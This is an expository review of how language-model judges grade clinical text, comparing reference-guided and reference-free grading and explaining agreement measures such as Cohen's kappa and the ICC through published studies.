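# Reference answers and the reliability of language-model judges in clinical evaluation

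## How a language model grades a medical answer, and two meanings of ground truth

A language-model judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that grades another system's output. Medical researchers use judges to grade answers to patients' questions, summaries of hospital stays and proposed diagnoses, mainly because judges save clinicians' time. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of judges in healthcare, describes one project in which clinicians spent 1,618 hours checking 13,290 statements against patients' records. In another, a judge scored a summary in 22 seconds, while a physician took about ten minutes. Use has grown fast. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 7 studies from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

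A language-model judge can make the same medical mistakes as the system it grades. One common safeguard is to give the judge a correct answer for reference. Researchers disagree about how necessary this is, and their disagreement is harder to follow because "ground truth" means the reference answer in some papers and human graders' scores in others.

### From question to verdict

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives a short formula for the procedure: combine the material to be graded with a context, pass both to a language model, and take the evaluation from the text it generates. In practice, a script builds a prompt from the question, the candidate answer (the output under evaluation), instructions that set the criterion and scale, and sometimes further material. The model often writes some reasoning before its verdict, which the script then extracts. The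 verdict may be a score from 1 to 5, a yes or no, or a choice.

The grading instructions can be brief or detailed. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026) wrote four versions for the same task. The simplest asked only for an accuracy score from 1 to 5. Another told the model to act as a specialist physician, a third defined accuracy, and the most detailed also described what each score means.

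Suppose a 70-year-old patient writes, "My knee hurts. Can I take ibuprofen?", and a chatbot replies, "Yes. Take 400 mg up to three times a day with food, for a few days." The patient's notes list warfarin, a blood thinner. Ibuprofen taken with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding, so the reply is wrong for this patient. Whether a language-model judge catches the error depends partly on which of four prompts it receives.

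| Condition | Added to the question and the reply | What the verdict can rest on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | No further text | The model's training. The dose is ordinary and nothing in the exchange mentions warfarin. |
| Rubric (a list of written criteria) | "Asks about other medicines, including blood thinners." "States a daily limit." | Each criterion in turn. The reply fails the first and meets the second. |
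| Source record (material the reply had to respect) | The patient's medication list, with warfarin on it | The conflict between the list and the reply, if the model recognises the interaction. |
| Reference answer (an answer the evaluators take to be correct) | "No. Ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding. Paracetamol is safer; call the clinic if the pain persists." | The contradiction between the reply and the reference. |

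Grading under the last condition is called reference-guided judging, and grading under the other three is reference-free. The conditions differ in how much medical knowledge the judge needs. With a rubric, whoever wrote the criteria has already decided that blood thinners matter. A medication list shows that the patient takes one, but the model must supply the pharmacology. A reference answer turns the task largely into a comparison of two texts, so the grade depends less on the judge's medical knowledge and more on the quality of the reference. Evaluators can also combine conditions, for instance by providing both a rubric and a reference.

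Real evaluations use all of these arrangements. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench* is an open implementation of a benchmark that OpenAI built with physicians. Its judge receives a conversation and a single physician-written criterion and returns "met" or "not met", so one conversation may take 10 to 20 calls. VeriFact, a system that Genovese and colleagues describe, retrieves facts from a patient's record and has the judge decide whether they support each statement in a hospital summary. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark of real patients' questions, puts a physician's answer in the judge's prompt. The judge awards 1 only if the candidate answer matches the physician's explanation, next steps, warnings and level of urgency and adds no factual error. Partial matches earn 0.5, and wrong or dangerous answers earn 0.

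The source record and the reference both give the judge information from outside its training, but for discharge summaries, at least, their contents differ greatly. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) split the physician-written summaries of 200 hospital admissions into 33,522 separate facts and used a language model to look for each one in the earlier clinical notes. Only 18.8% had identifiable support. The rest were not necessarily wrong, because a physician writing at discharge may record new decisions, follow-up plans or conversations with the patient that no earlier note contains. But a chatbot that reproduced every supported fact would still miss about four fifths of the reference. A judge comparing that summary with the physician's version could therefore mark it down heavily, even though a judge comparing it with the notes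 would find nothing wrong.

### One answer at a time, or two

So far the judge has graded one answer at a time. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) calls this single answer grading; medical papers often call it pointwise scoring. In pairwise comparison, the judge instead receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. This works well for small differences in quality, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, and the order of the answers can affect the result. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped their order, its preference stayed the same only 65% of the time. They proposed asking twice, once in each order, and counting a win only if the same answer won both times.

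Language models that judge medical answers mostly score one answer at a time, which is called pointwise scoring. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found it in 42 of 49 studies. Pointwise scoring suits medicine because a pairwise comparison can rank two replies about ibuprofen without showing whether either is safe.

### Why medicine moved away from word overlap

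Before language-model judges, evaluators mostly scored free text by comparing its wording with that of a reference. BLEU, a formula from machine translation, measures how many of the text's runs of one to four words also occur in the reference, and lowers the score of texts that are too short. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come between them. *WILSON* (2026), a paper on generating pathology reports, points out that BLEU gives no credit for synonyms or paraphrase. Clinical writing is full of both. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) gives the example of a "burning chest sensation" that a doctor writes down as "heartburn". Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on 150 chatbot answers about rare lymphatic diseases. BLEU's scores had a correlation of 0.361 with physicians' scores and ROUGE-L's 0.325, against 0.758 for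 the best judge with a reference. The formulas did better on reports for cone-beam CT scans, where *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026) found correlations with an absolute value of 0.53 to 0.56 between the two formulas and clinicians' preferences. BLEU and ROUGE cannot produce a score without a reference, but a judge can, so evaluators who use judges have to decide whether the reference is worth keeping.

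### Two meanings of ground truth

In *ThReadMed-QA*, "ground truth" is the physician's answer that goes into the judge's prompt. In a study that Genovese and colleagues summarise, Diekmann and colleagues used the term for the median of three experts' labels for a chatbot answer. The three experts each labelled 1,080 answers on qualities such as missing content and possible harm, and Diekmann and colleagues compared the judges' labels with the medians.

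The first kind of ground truth is a reference answer, which the judge receives as input. The second is a set of physician labels, or clinicians' verdicts on the candidate answers, used to check the judge's output. In the ibuprofen case, the reference answer is the text that begins "No. Ibuprofen with warfarin", and the physician label is the word "incorrect", attached to the chatbot's reply.

Reference answers and labels are produced separately, so a study can have one without the other. Someone writes a reference answer once per question, and it can be used for every system that answers that question. A label applies to a single answer, so a new chatbot needs new labels. In the rare-disease study, 25 questions needed only 25 reference answers, but labeling the 175 chatbot answers took 525 scores because three physicians scored each one.

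HealthBench tests its own judges against labels, comparing each "met" or "not met" verdict with a physician consensus on the same criterion, and gives the judges no reference answer. In the opposite case, a team gives a judge reference answers from an exam key and reports the scores without asking any clinician to check a sample. The reference may well have made the judge better, but nobody has measured how good the judge is. It is hard to say how often this happens, but Li, Akhtar and colleagues found that 13 of their 49 studies involved no human experts in validation.

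Zhao and colleagues used both kinds of ground truth. They took their reference answers from GPT-4 because physicians had rated its answers highest, at 4.77 out of 5 on average. They checked the judge's grades against labels, which were the mean scores of three specialists.

Sometimes the two kinds of ground truth, the reference answer and the human labels, are not independent. In *No Free Labels* (2025), a study of judges on mathematics, reasoning and finance questions, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues gave their human annotators the reference answer before asking for labels. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) did the same with six medical experts, who marked 200 answers each. This makes the labelling easier and probably more consistent, but an error in the reference could lead the experts and the judge to make the same mistake, which would inflate their agreement.

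### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of candidate answers on which the judge and the physicians give the same verdict. Its weakness is that two graders can agree often by luck, especially when most answers deserve the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each grader assigned "correct" and "incorrect" at random while keeping the same overall proportions of each. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

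If physicians mark 80 of 100 answers correct and a judge marks all 100 correct, the two agree on 80 answers, so pₒ is 0.80. By chance, both would mark an answer correct with probability 0.80 × 1.00 and incorrect with probability 0.20 × 0, so pₑ is also 0.80. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), which is 0. The judge has over-credited all 20 incorrect answers, meaning it marked them correct, but the 80% agreement doesn't show this. A second judge that accepts 70 of the 80 correct answers and rejects 10 of the 20 incorrect ones also has 80% raw agreement, but its pₑ is 0.68 and its kappa is about 0.38.

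Real data sets are often lopsided in this way. In *MAM-AI* (2026), a project on a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, physicians had marked 77% of 6,853 items as meeting their criterion, so a judge that marked every item "met" would have agreed with them 77% of the time. The team therefore reported agreement separately for the items physicians had marked "met" and "not met". Li, Li and colleagues cite a study of discharge summaries and educator dialogues in which raw agreement was 80% but kappa was 0.59.

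Some rubric studies report macro F1 instead. The F1 score for a verdict combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with how often it gives that verdict when the physicians did. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of these scores, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, prefers it to raw agreement for this reason. The judge that marks every answer correct scores 0.89 on "correct" and 0 on "incorrect", for a macro F1 of 0.44.

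Scores on a scale need other measures. Rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ordering of the answers matches the physicians', from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). Spearman's rho replaces each score with its rank and correlates the ranks. Kendall's tau, in its basic form, is the share of answer pairs that the two graders order alike minus the share they order differently. Neither measure detects a judge that scores every answer too high by the same amount. If physicians give four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, both correlations are 1, although the two never agree on a score.

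The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) can pick up that generosity. It is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

ICC = answer variance / (answer variance + grader variance + residual variance)

This is the version for absolute agreement, in which a grader's habit of scoring high or low reduces the result. In the example above, the ICC is 0.77. Other versions leave out grader variance, so two ICCs are comparable only if they are of the same type. Researchers also use the ICC to measure agreement among physicians. It was 0.852 for the three specialists in the rare-disease study.

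A judge's agreement with experts on one criterion is a poor guide to its agreement on another. On average, Diekmann and colleagues' judges matched the experts' labels 97.6% of the time on whether an answer fitted the scientific consensus, but 48.6% of the time on empathy. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of second opinions from language models, therefore recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for every criterion.

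There are three positions on whether the judge should also have a reference answer. The first is that a judge cannot reliably grade an answer to a question it could not have answered itself, so it needs a correct reference. The second is that a capable judge with clear criteria can do without one. The third is that a reference can mislead the judge, because it may be wrong or may be only one of several acceptable answers.

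## The case that a judge needs a correct reference answer

On this view, a judge without a reference answer has to solve the problem before it can grade the response. Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 12 kg, and a chatbot answers "240 mg per dose". The judge has to recall that the usual dose is 15 mg per kilogram, calculate 180 mg, and see that 240 mg is too much. If the prompt contains a reference answer of 180 mg, the judge only has to compare the two numbers. Without the reference, a judge that fails to solve the problem will compare the chatbot's answer with a wrong answer of its own, or with nothing.

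If this is right, a model should be able to grade answers to questions it cannot answer itself, as long as it has the reference answer. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), an early study of judges on free-form questions, found that models that had answered a question wrongly still graded other answers to it accurately once they had the reference.

The weak point of the argument is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Someone who could never factor 8,051 can confirm in a minute that it equals 83 × 97. A judge might likewise recognise a bad answer to a question it would have got wrong itself. But the checker can multiply the factors without having known them beforehand, and many medical answers come with no such test. A judge cannot tell from the words "240 mg per dose" alone that the figure is too high. Studies need to measure how well judges grade questions they cannot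 answer correctly, which the usual way of reporting a judge's accuracy does not do.

### How an average hides the failure

Imagine a judge that can answer 90% of the questions in a test. It grades answers to those questions correctly 95% of the time, and answers to the remaining questions 55% of the time. Its overall accuracy is

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.55 = 0.91

A hypothetical judge with 91% accuracy would look good in most papers. Over 1,000 answers, it might make 45 mistakes on the 900 answers to questions it can handle and another 45 on the remaining 100. Half its errors would then fall on a tenth of the answers, where its verdicts are barely better than chance. Those 100 answers are to the questions that are hardest for the judge, which are often the ones that separate a good medical system from a mediocre one.

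The judge's average accuracy also depends on the test. On a harder set, where it could answer only 60% of the questions, the same judge would be right 79% of the time. A team that validates its judge on easy questions and then uses it on difficult ones will overestimate its accuracy. Researchers can see this problem only if they separate the questions the judge can answer from those it can't.

### What happens on questions the judge got wrong

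Krumdick and colleagues made that split. Nine analysts at a financial services company supplied 80 two-part conversations, with a reference answer for each of the 160 questions. Writing and checking each question and answer took about an hour. In one conversation, a company leases telephones for its sales staff, and the model has to work out the effect on the year-end accounts.

Krumdick and colleagues also added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, the benchmark that Zheng and colleagues introduced. MT-Bench's reference answers came from GPT-4, and 15 of the 40 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning, so Krumdick and colleagues rewrote the faulty ones by hand before using them. In one, GPT-4 dropped a minus sign when calculating the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), got 0 instead of 3, and concluded that there was no triangle.

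Six language models each answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 candidate answers. Three annotators labelled each answer "Correct", "Incorrect" or "Not sure", and they had to reject an answer if any part was wrong. They reached no clear verdict on 14% of the answers. In the labels that Krumdick and colleagues released, for example, a GPT-4o answer from a conversation about pension plans received one "Correct" and two "Not sure". The researchers dropped the answers without a clear verdict, which left 1,036 for the judges to grade one at a time.

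Five of the six models then acted as judges. Each graded every answer five times, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers varied only the reference, across five conditions. In three of them, the judge had no reference, its own unchecked answer to the question, or the human-written reference. In the other two, it had a version of the human-written reference that people had edited to reach a false conclusion in the same style, or a randomly chosen reference from a different question.

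The judges had also answered the questions, so the researchers knew which ones each judge had got wrong. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the annotators for the first three conditions, from the April 2026 version of Krumdick and colleagues' paper.

| Judge | Judge had answered correctly: no reference | Own answer | Human reference | Judge had answered wrongly: no reference | Own answer | Human reference |
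|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

On questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly, its agreement with the annotators was 0.16, not far above chance. A human-written reference raised it to 0.81. Using its own wrong answer as the reference did not help. The other four judges show the same pattern. With a reworded prompt, GPT-4o's figures were 0.10 and 0.67, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, though agreement rose under both prompts. The margins of error are wide, at about 0.14 either way for GPT-4o under the first prompt, because its figures rest on only the 60 or so questions, out of 200, on which it failed to earn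 a "Correct".

In the table, GPT-4o with a human reference agreed with the annotators more closely on questions it had failed (kappa 0.81) than on questions it had answered correctly (0.59). This is probably because kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, which differs between the two groups, and not because the model grades better when it doesn't know the answer. Krumdick and colleagues also give F1 scores, which are easier to compare. The human reference raised GPT-4o's F1 from 0.83 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly, and from 0.34 to 0.84 on questions it had answered wrongly.

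The judges did a little better when they had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. On questions they had themselves answered incorrectly, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.30 without a reference, and Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.39. A judge can therefore have some ability to grade questions it cannot answer, and seeing two answers side by side seems to help. But GPT-4o's kappa on this task fell to 0.16 when its own wrong answer was the reference, and rose to 0.83 with a human reference.

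A good reference also made up for a weaker judge. Over all the questions, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, had a kappa of 0.63 when given human references, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o without them. A team with a fixed budget might therefore gain more by paying experts to write references than by paying for a stronger judge, at least with models like these.

A false reference can be worse for a judge than no reference. Krumdick and colleagues tested the edited references on the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, and combined the results of all five judges. Kappa was 0.69 with the human reference, 0.50 with the random one, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the false one. Judges appear to disregard text that is plainly about something else, whereas a plausible false answer leads them to reject correct answers.

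The kappa of 0.21 overstates how useful the false references were. A judge that followed them exactly would mark nearly every answer incorrect, giving a kappa close to 0. The judges' kappa was higher partly because they made reasoning errors and partly because GPT-4o sometimes detected the error in the reference and overrode it. Overriding a false reference helps, but *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that scores become unreliable whenever a reference conflicts with what the judge learned in training.

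Krumdick and colleagues conclude that an evaluator can trust a judge only if the judge can answer the question itself or has a correct reference. They require a person to check the reference but not to write it.

### How much of the agreement is built in

The annotators had the same human-written references as the judges, which may have inflated the agreement between annotators and judges. The annotators' guidelines required them to note any error they found in a reference but to enter the grade "as if the reference is correct". The judges' prompt also described the reference as always correct.

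One of the published finance questions shows how a debatable reference could raise agreement in this way. It asks for the loan-to-value ratio of one class of securities. The reference answer is 35%, calculated by dividing by the collateral's appraised value minus $20.35 million, the part of the loan that the sponsor has to keep. Dividing by the full appraised value gives 33%. Whichever convention is better, the guidelines required annotators to mark 33% as incorrect, and a judge with the reference would do the same. A judge without it might accept 33% and so appear wrong.

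The problem is worse than a general inflation of the scores, because a judge that had answered 33% would also count as having failed the question. Any flawed or debatable reference therefore adds cases to the group where the reference seems to help most. In those cases, the judge disagrees with the annotators until it is given the reference.

Faulty reference answers are unlikely to explain most of the effect. Other analysts checked the finance references, and any correction went through the same check. For faulty answers to produce the jump from 0.16 to 0.81, they would have to affect a large share of the questions GPT-4o failed.

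The study also contains a partial test. For the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues gave the judges GPT-4o's answer as the reference instead of the human one. The annotators had not used these answers as their key. Among judges that had failed those questions, kappa was 0.22 with no reference, 0.52 with GPT-4o's answer and 0.57 with the human reference. Most of the gain therefore remains when the judge and the annotators use different reference texts. The test is only partial because the annotators had approved GPT-4o's answers by comparing them with the human key. A cleaner design would have a second group of experts label a sample of answers without seeing any reference.

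Some of the gain may also come from simply matching the candidate answer to the reference. When a question has a single acceptable answer, a correct candidate answer largely repeats the reference, and *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gives this as one reason why judges with a reference so rarely reject correct answers. This is not a flaw if the aim is accurate grading, but the result may not carry over to questions with several good answers. Krumdick and colleagues asked for questions with unambiguous answers and then removed the cases that still divided the annotators, so their data favour references more than a typical set of patients' questions would.

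The study has two other limits for a medical team. First, all five judges are 2024 models. Today's models would answer many more of these questions correctly, so there would be fewer questions where a reference matters most. They would still get some wrong when the questions are hard for them, and people who evaluate the newest systems tend to look for hard questions. Second, the study has no medical content. It is good evidence that a judge's grading depends on what it can answer, but it doesn't measure how large the effect would be on discharge summaries or replies to patients.

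### Why the errors run towards leniency

Judges without a reference answer mostly err by giving too much credit. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges without references on responses to 5,000 prompts and found that the scores bunched near the top of the scale. Its explanation is that most responses look strong in isolation. A judge looking for flaws will notice when a reply contradicts itself or ignores the question, but not when a fluent reply's only fault is a wrong number.

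A judge may also share the candidate's mistake. Suppose a model has learned that the dose of paracetamol is 20 mg per kilogram. As a chatbot it will tell the parent to give 240 mg, and as a judge it will calculate 240 mg again and approve the answer. Consistent with this, Krumdick and colleagues found that judges, on average, accepted wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves. The gap was especially large when judges had no reference or used one they had written themselves, and a human reference made it smaller.

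*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, found that accepting wrong answers accounted for between 60% and 65% of its three best judges' errors. Because this is a share of all errors, it depends on how many of the candidate answers were wrong.

A lenient judge inflates a system's score by more than one would expect from the judge's accuracy. The imaginary judge described earlier is right on 55 of the 100 answers to questions it cannot answer. If 30 of the 100 answers are correct and 70 are wrong, the judge could reach that figure by accepting 27 of the correct ones and rejecting 28 of the wrong ones. It would also accept the other 42 wrong answers, and so report that the system answered 69 questions correctly, more than twice the true number. If the errors had run equally in both directions, many would have cancelled out in the total.

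Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested over-crediting most directly in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, published in July. They first measured the judges' knowledge of the task, then had the judges grade answers with and without a reference, varying where the reference appeared in the prompt. Across three languages, the judges tended to accept incorrect answers when they had no reference. Adding one reversed up to 85% of the correct-or-incorrect verdicts in some settings.

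The 85% is the largest effect Kranti and Vajjala found, rather than a typical one. A reversed verdict may still be wrong, because a judge that copied an incorrect reference answer would also reverse its verdicts. They therefore compared a subset of the verdicts with human annotations and found that the changes generally brought the judges closer to the human graders. This supports the view that the first verdicts were too generous, but only for the answers that people had also graded.

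They give milder advice than Krumdick and colleagues, recommending that researchers grade a sample with references before relying on a judge without them. This allows reference-free judging on tasks where a team has checked that the reference makes little difference.

Such checks matter most where few people can do them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched an archive of computational linguistics papers and found 650 that mentioned language-model judges. Only 33 of them focused on several languages or on languages with little training data, and according to the survey, this work tends to trust the judges too much. A clinic whose patients speak a language with little training data has few bilingual physicians to call on. This gives it a strong reason to use a judge, but also leaves it few people who could notice if the judge were too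 lenient.

### Why agreement among judges is not accuracy

A team without reference answers can rely on agreement among several judges only if the judges make different mistakes. This approach can fail even when the judges have a reference answer, as a study of the Thai bar examination shows.

Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, asked three trained examiners and 26 language models to grade the same 15 essay answers. Every grader was given the question, the official grading rules, a reference answer and the candidate's essay. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for any number of graders and for scores on a scale. Alpha was 0.77 among three of the strongest language models and 0.36 among the human examiners.

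The difference in agreement between the models and the examiners is weak evidence that the models are better graders, because it came entirely from five of the 15 answers, all to the same question. On the other ten, agreement within each group was the same, with an alpha of 0.75. In three of the five, the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the legal provision that the reference treats as decisive, and the grading rules do not cover this case. Two examiners gave these three answers between 6 and 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

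Of the 26 models, 22 agreed with the lenient pair, and none consistently scored in the strict examiner's range. The models agreed closely because they shared one reading of the rules, but their agreement doesn't show whether that reading is right. If the researchers had picked graders by how well each correlated with all the others, the three qualified examiners would have ranked 22nd, 24th and 27th out of 29. The study covers only 15 essays, so its exact figures could easily change, but the argument that agreement doesn't establish correctness does not depend on them.

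A shared reference can make judges agree even when it is wrong. If several judges received GPT-4's faulty solution to the triangle problem and followed it, they would all reject the correct area of 3. Removing a reference may well make judges agree less. That would show that the reference had made their verdicts more alike, but only a comparison with the right answers could show whether it had made them more accurate.

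The Thai study offers some support for the claim that a reference can stand in for knowledge. Eight of the models had also taken the exam. Grok 4.1 Fast scored only 8 out of 30, but when it acted as a judge, its scores correlated at 0.48 and 0.75 with those of the two lenient examiners. GPT-5.4 Pro, which had scored 16, correlated at 0.61 and 0.57. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that exam results are a bad guide for choosing a judge. That seems too broad, since Claude 4.6 Opus, one of the two best exam-takers, correlated at 0.74 and 0.72, and some of the weaker exam-takers did much worse than Grok as judges. With the reference in the prompt, a model that fails the exam can sometimes grade as well as one that passes, but ability still seems to help.

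There is direct evidence that judges without a reference answer make overlapping mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 HealthBench items that one judge had got wrong. Three other judges repeated the error in 55.8% of their verdicts on those items, compared with the 27.5% expected if mistakes were independent. Running the same judge repeatedly is no safer. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on a dental hygiene coaching chatbot, describes earlier work in which two small judges each gave almost the same scores on every run, but their scores correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

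Overlapping mistakes also limit how much a vote can help. Across the data sets in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the median verdict of the three judges was never more accurate than the best single judge, and on one set it was 12.8 percentage points less accurate. The comparison somewhat favours the single judge, because the researchers used the same items to identify which judge was best. They needed human labels to do so.

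## The case that a capable judge with clear criteria can do without a reference answer

When Krumdick and colleagues withheld the reference, their judges had only a question and a candidate answer, so any further knowledge had to come from training. Clinical evaluations can often also give the judge source material, such as the notes behind a summary of a patient's history or the hospital's own guidance that advice before an operation should follow. The argument for reference-free judging is that this material, or a list of criteria from physicians, can take the place of a reference answer.

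Often a judge also has to work without a reference answer, because few clinical outputs come with one. *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) describes a US clinic that receives an estimated 5,000 patient messages a day. If a clinician spent five minutes writing a reference reply to each, the work would take more than 400 hours a day, and the clinic could send those replies to patients instead of using the chatbot. Clinicians can write references for a test set of a few hundred messages, but not for monitoring a chatbot in daily use.

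### Grading summaries against the patient's notes

Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, tested judges on summaries of a patient's three to five earlier visits, meant to prepare a clinician for the next one. Seven human evaluators had already scored 200 such summaries with the PDSQI-9, which covers nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. Eight are scored from 1 to 5, and the ninth is a yes-or-no check for stigmatising language. The researchers used 160 summaries for development and kept 40 for the test.

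Like the human evaluators, the judge received the patient's notes, the summary and the PDSQI-9 rubric, but no ideal summary for comparison. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, also had five worked examples in its prompt. It scored each summary seven times, and the researchers compared its median scores with the evaluators' medians. The ICC was 0.818 (95% confidence interval 0.772 to 0.854). Each evaluation took 22 seconds, compared with ten minutes for a human evaluator, and cost about 5 cents.

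The judge's ability made a large difference. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, reached an ICC of only 0.332, and 0.560 after further training. Evaluators gave one summary a median score of 2 out of 5 for synthesis. GPT-4o gave it a 5, citing its grouping of themes. o3-mini gave it a 2 because the summary listed loosely grouped facts without identifying the acute problem for an emergency physician.

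Croxford and colleagues also replaced one of the seven evaluators with the judge and found no significant change in the ICC, though one grader in seven has limited influence on it. In a second experiment, on 31 lists of patients' diagnoses, the judge did have a reference answer, and the ICC was lower, at 0.710. The reference answer may not explain the difference, because the task and the rubric also changed.

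An ICC that covers all nine qualities at once can hide large errors on some of them. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, looked for such errors in German documents from a university hospital. They tested six open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers, in three formats:

- Pointwise scoring: the judge rated summaries of medical reports and nursing notes on an adapted PDSQI-9.
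- Pairwise comparison: the judge chose between a human-written discharge summary and a model's.
- Error detection: the judge marked whether a passage in a letter to a cancer patient contained an error.

The article describes the judge's input as a criterion plus one text or a pair of texts. It mentions no answer key, and the full prompts are in a supplement.

For each format, Pakull and colleagues picked a judge that agreed well with the clinicians and counted the decisions that would change if it replaced them. The judges gave a different score in 57.2% of ratings, chose a different winner in 41.7% of comparisons and missed 10.2% of the major or critical errors. The 41.7% figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 35 pairs of summaries. The error-detecting judge's low miss rate came with many false alarms.

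These results conflict with Croxford and colleagues' less than they seem to. A 4 in place of a 5 counts as a small error in the ICC but as a changed decision in the 57.2% figure. Pakull and colleagues' agreement coefficient, which also penalizes near misses only lightly, was between 0.62 and 0.87 for the report summaries. Clinicians don't always give identical scores either. On the nursing summaries, most of the judges were about as close to the panel's median as the human benchmark was, though on the report summaries all were further away.

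The errors were also lopsided, which matters more than their number. On the report summaries, the share of items where the selected judge rated accuracy higher than the clinicians did exceeded the share where it rated accuracy lower by 63.8 percentage points. It tended to rate thoroughness too low. A hospital that relied on these scores would think its summaries were more accurate than its clinicians do.

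Pakull and colleagues also tested whether clearer criteria help. One prompt contained the criteria from the clinicians' rating form, and another added detailed rules from the codebook used to train the clinicians. With the rules, all six judges' pointwise scores moved further from the clinicians' scores. Example judgments brought three judges' scores closer. They suggest that written rules override a model's existing interpretation of a word like "thorough", while examples refine it. In error detection, however, the same rules helped four judges find more errors. Instructions that work for a team's physicians therefore may not work for its judge.

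### Grading replies to patients

Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, studied 1,285 real exchanges between 112 patients and a chatbot that answers questions before and after procedures at two Mayo Clinic sites. For each exchange, two physicians from a pool of three independently judged whether the question was within the chatbot's remit and whether the chatbot had handled it properly, which gives four categories. They settled disagreements by discussion and called in the third physician if necessary.

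The judge worked through the same two decisions. Its prompt contained the patient's question, the reply, the procedure, rules for borderline cases and sample classifications. It also had excerpts from approved clinical guidance, including some from a store separate from the material the chatbot had retrieved. The team refined the prompt on 132 simulated questions and then used it unchanged on the real exchanges.

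The judge chose the same category as the physicians in 93.1% of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852. When the four categories are merged into "correct" and "incorrect", it accepted 35 of the 357 replies that the physicians had marked incorrect and rejected 50 of the 928 they had marked correct. By the judge's labels, the chatbot handled 71.1% of exchanges correctly, compared with 72.2% by the physicians' labels. The judge was therefore slightly stricter than the physicians overall, whereas many judges without references are lenient. In half of the 50 wrong rejections, the judge gave the reason that the chatbot had not answered the precise question, for instance about timing or technique.

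The result is strong evidence that a judge with suitable guidance can do without a reference answer. But the guidance is close to being a reference, because the study's definitions required a correct medical reply to have support from approved content, and the judge was given approved content. When no guidance applied, the judge could rely on what the model had learned in training, which brings back the risk of failure on questions it cannot answer. The study doesn't separate errors that arose this way from the others.

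The chatbot and the judge were also the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they might have shared mistakes. Physician labels offer some protection, because a wrong reply that the judge accepted would count among the 35, but a team without labels would miss it.

Hao and colleagues found a much larger gap between judges and clinicians. They took 157 questions from patients with prostate cancer and collected two replies to each, one from the care team and one from a GPT-4 chatbot. Three clinicians scored all 314 replies without knowing who had written them. They rated the care team higher on completeness, correctness and clarity, and the chatbot higher only on empathy. Four language-model judges (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1) then scored the same replies with the same rubric and access to the patients' records, but no reference answer. According to the article's main text, all four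 preferred the chatbot on every quality.

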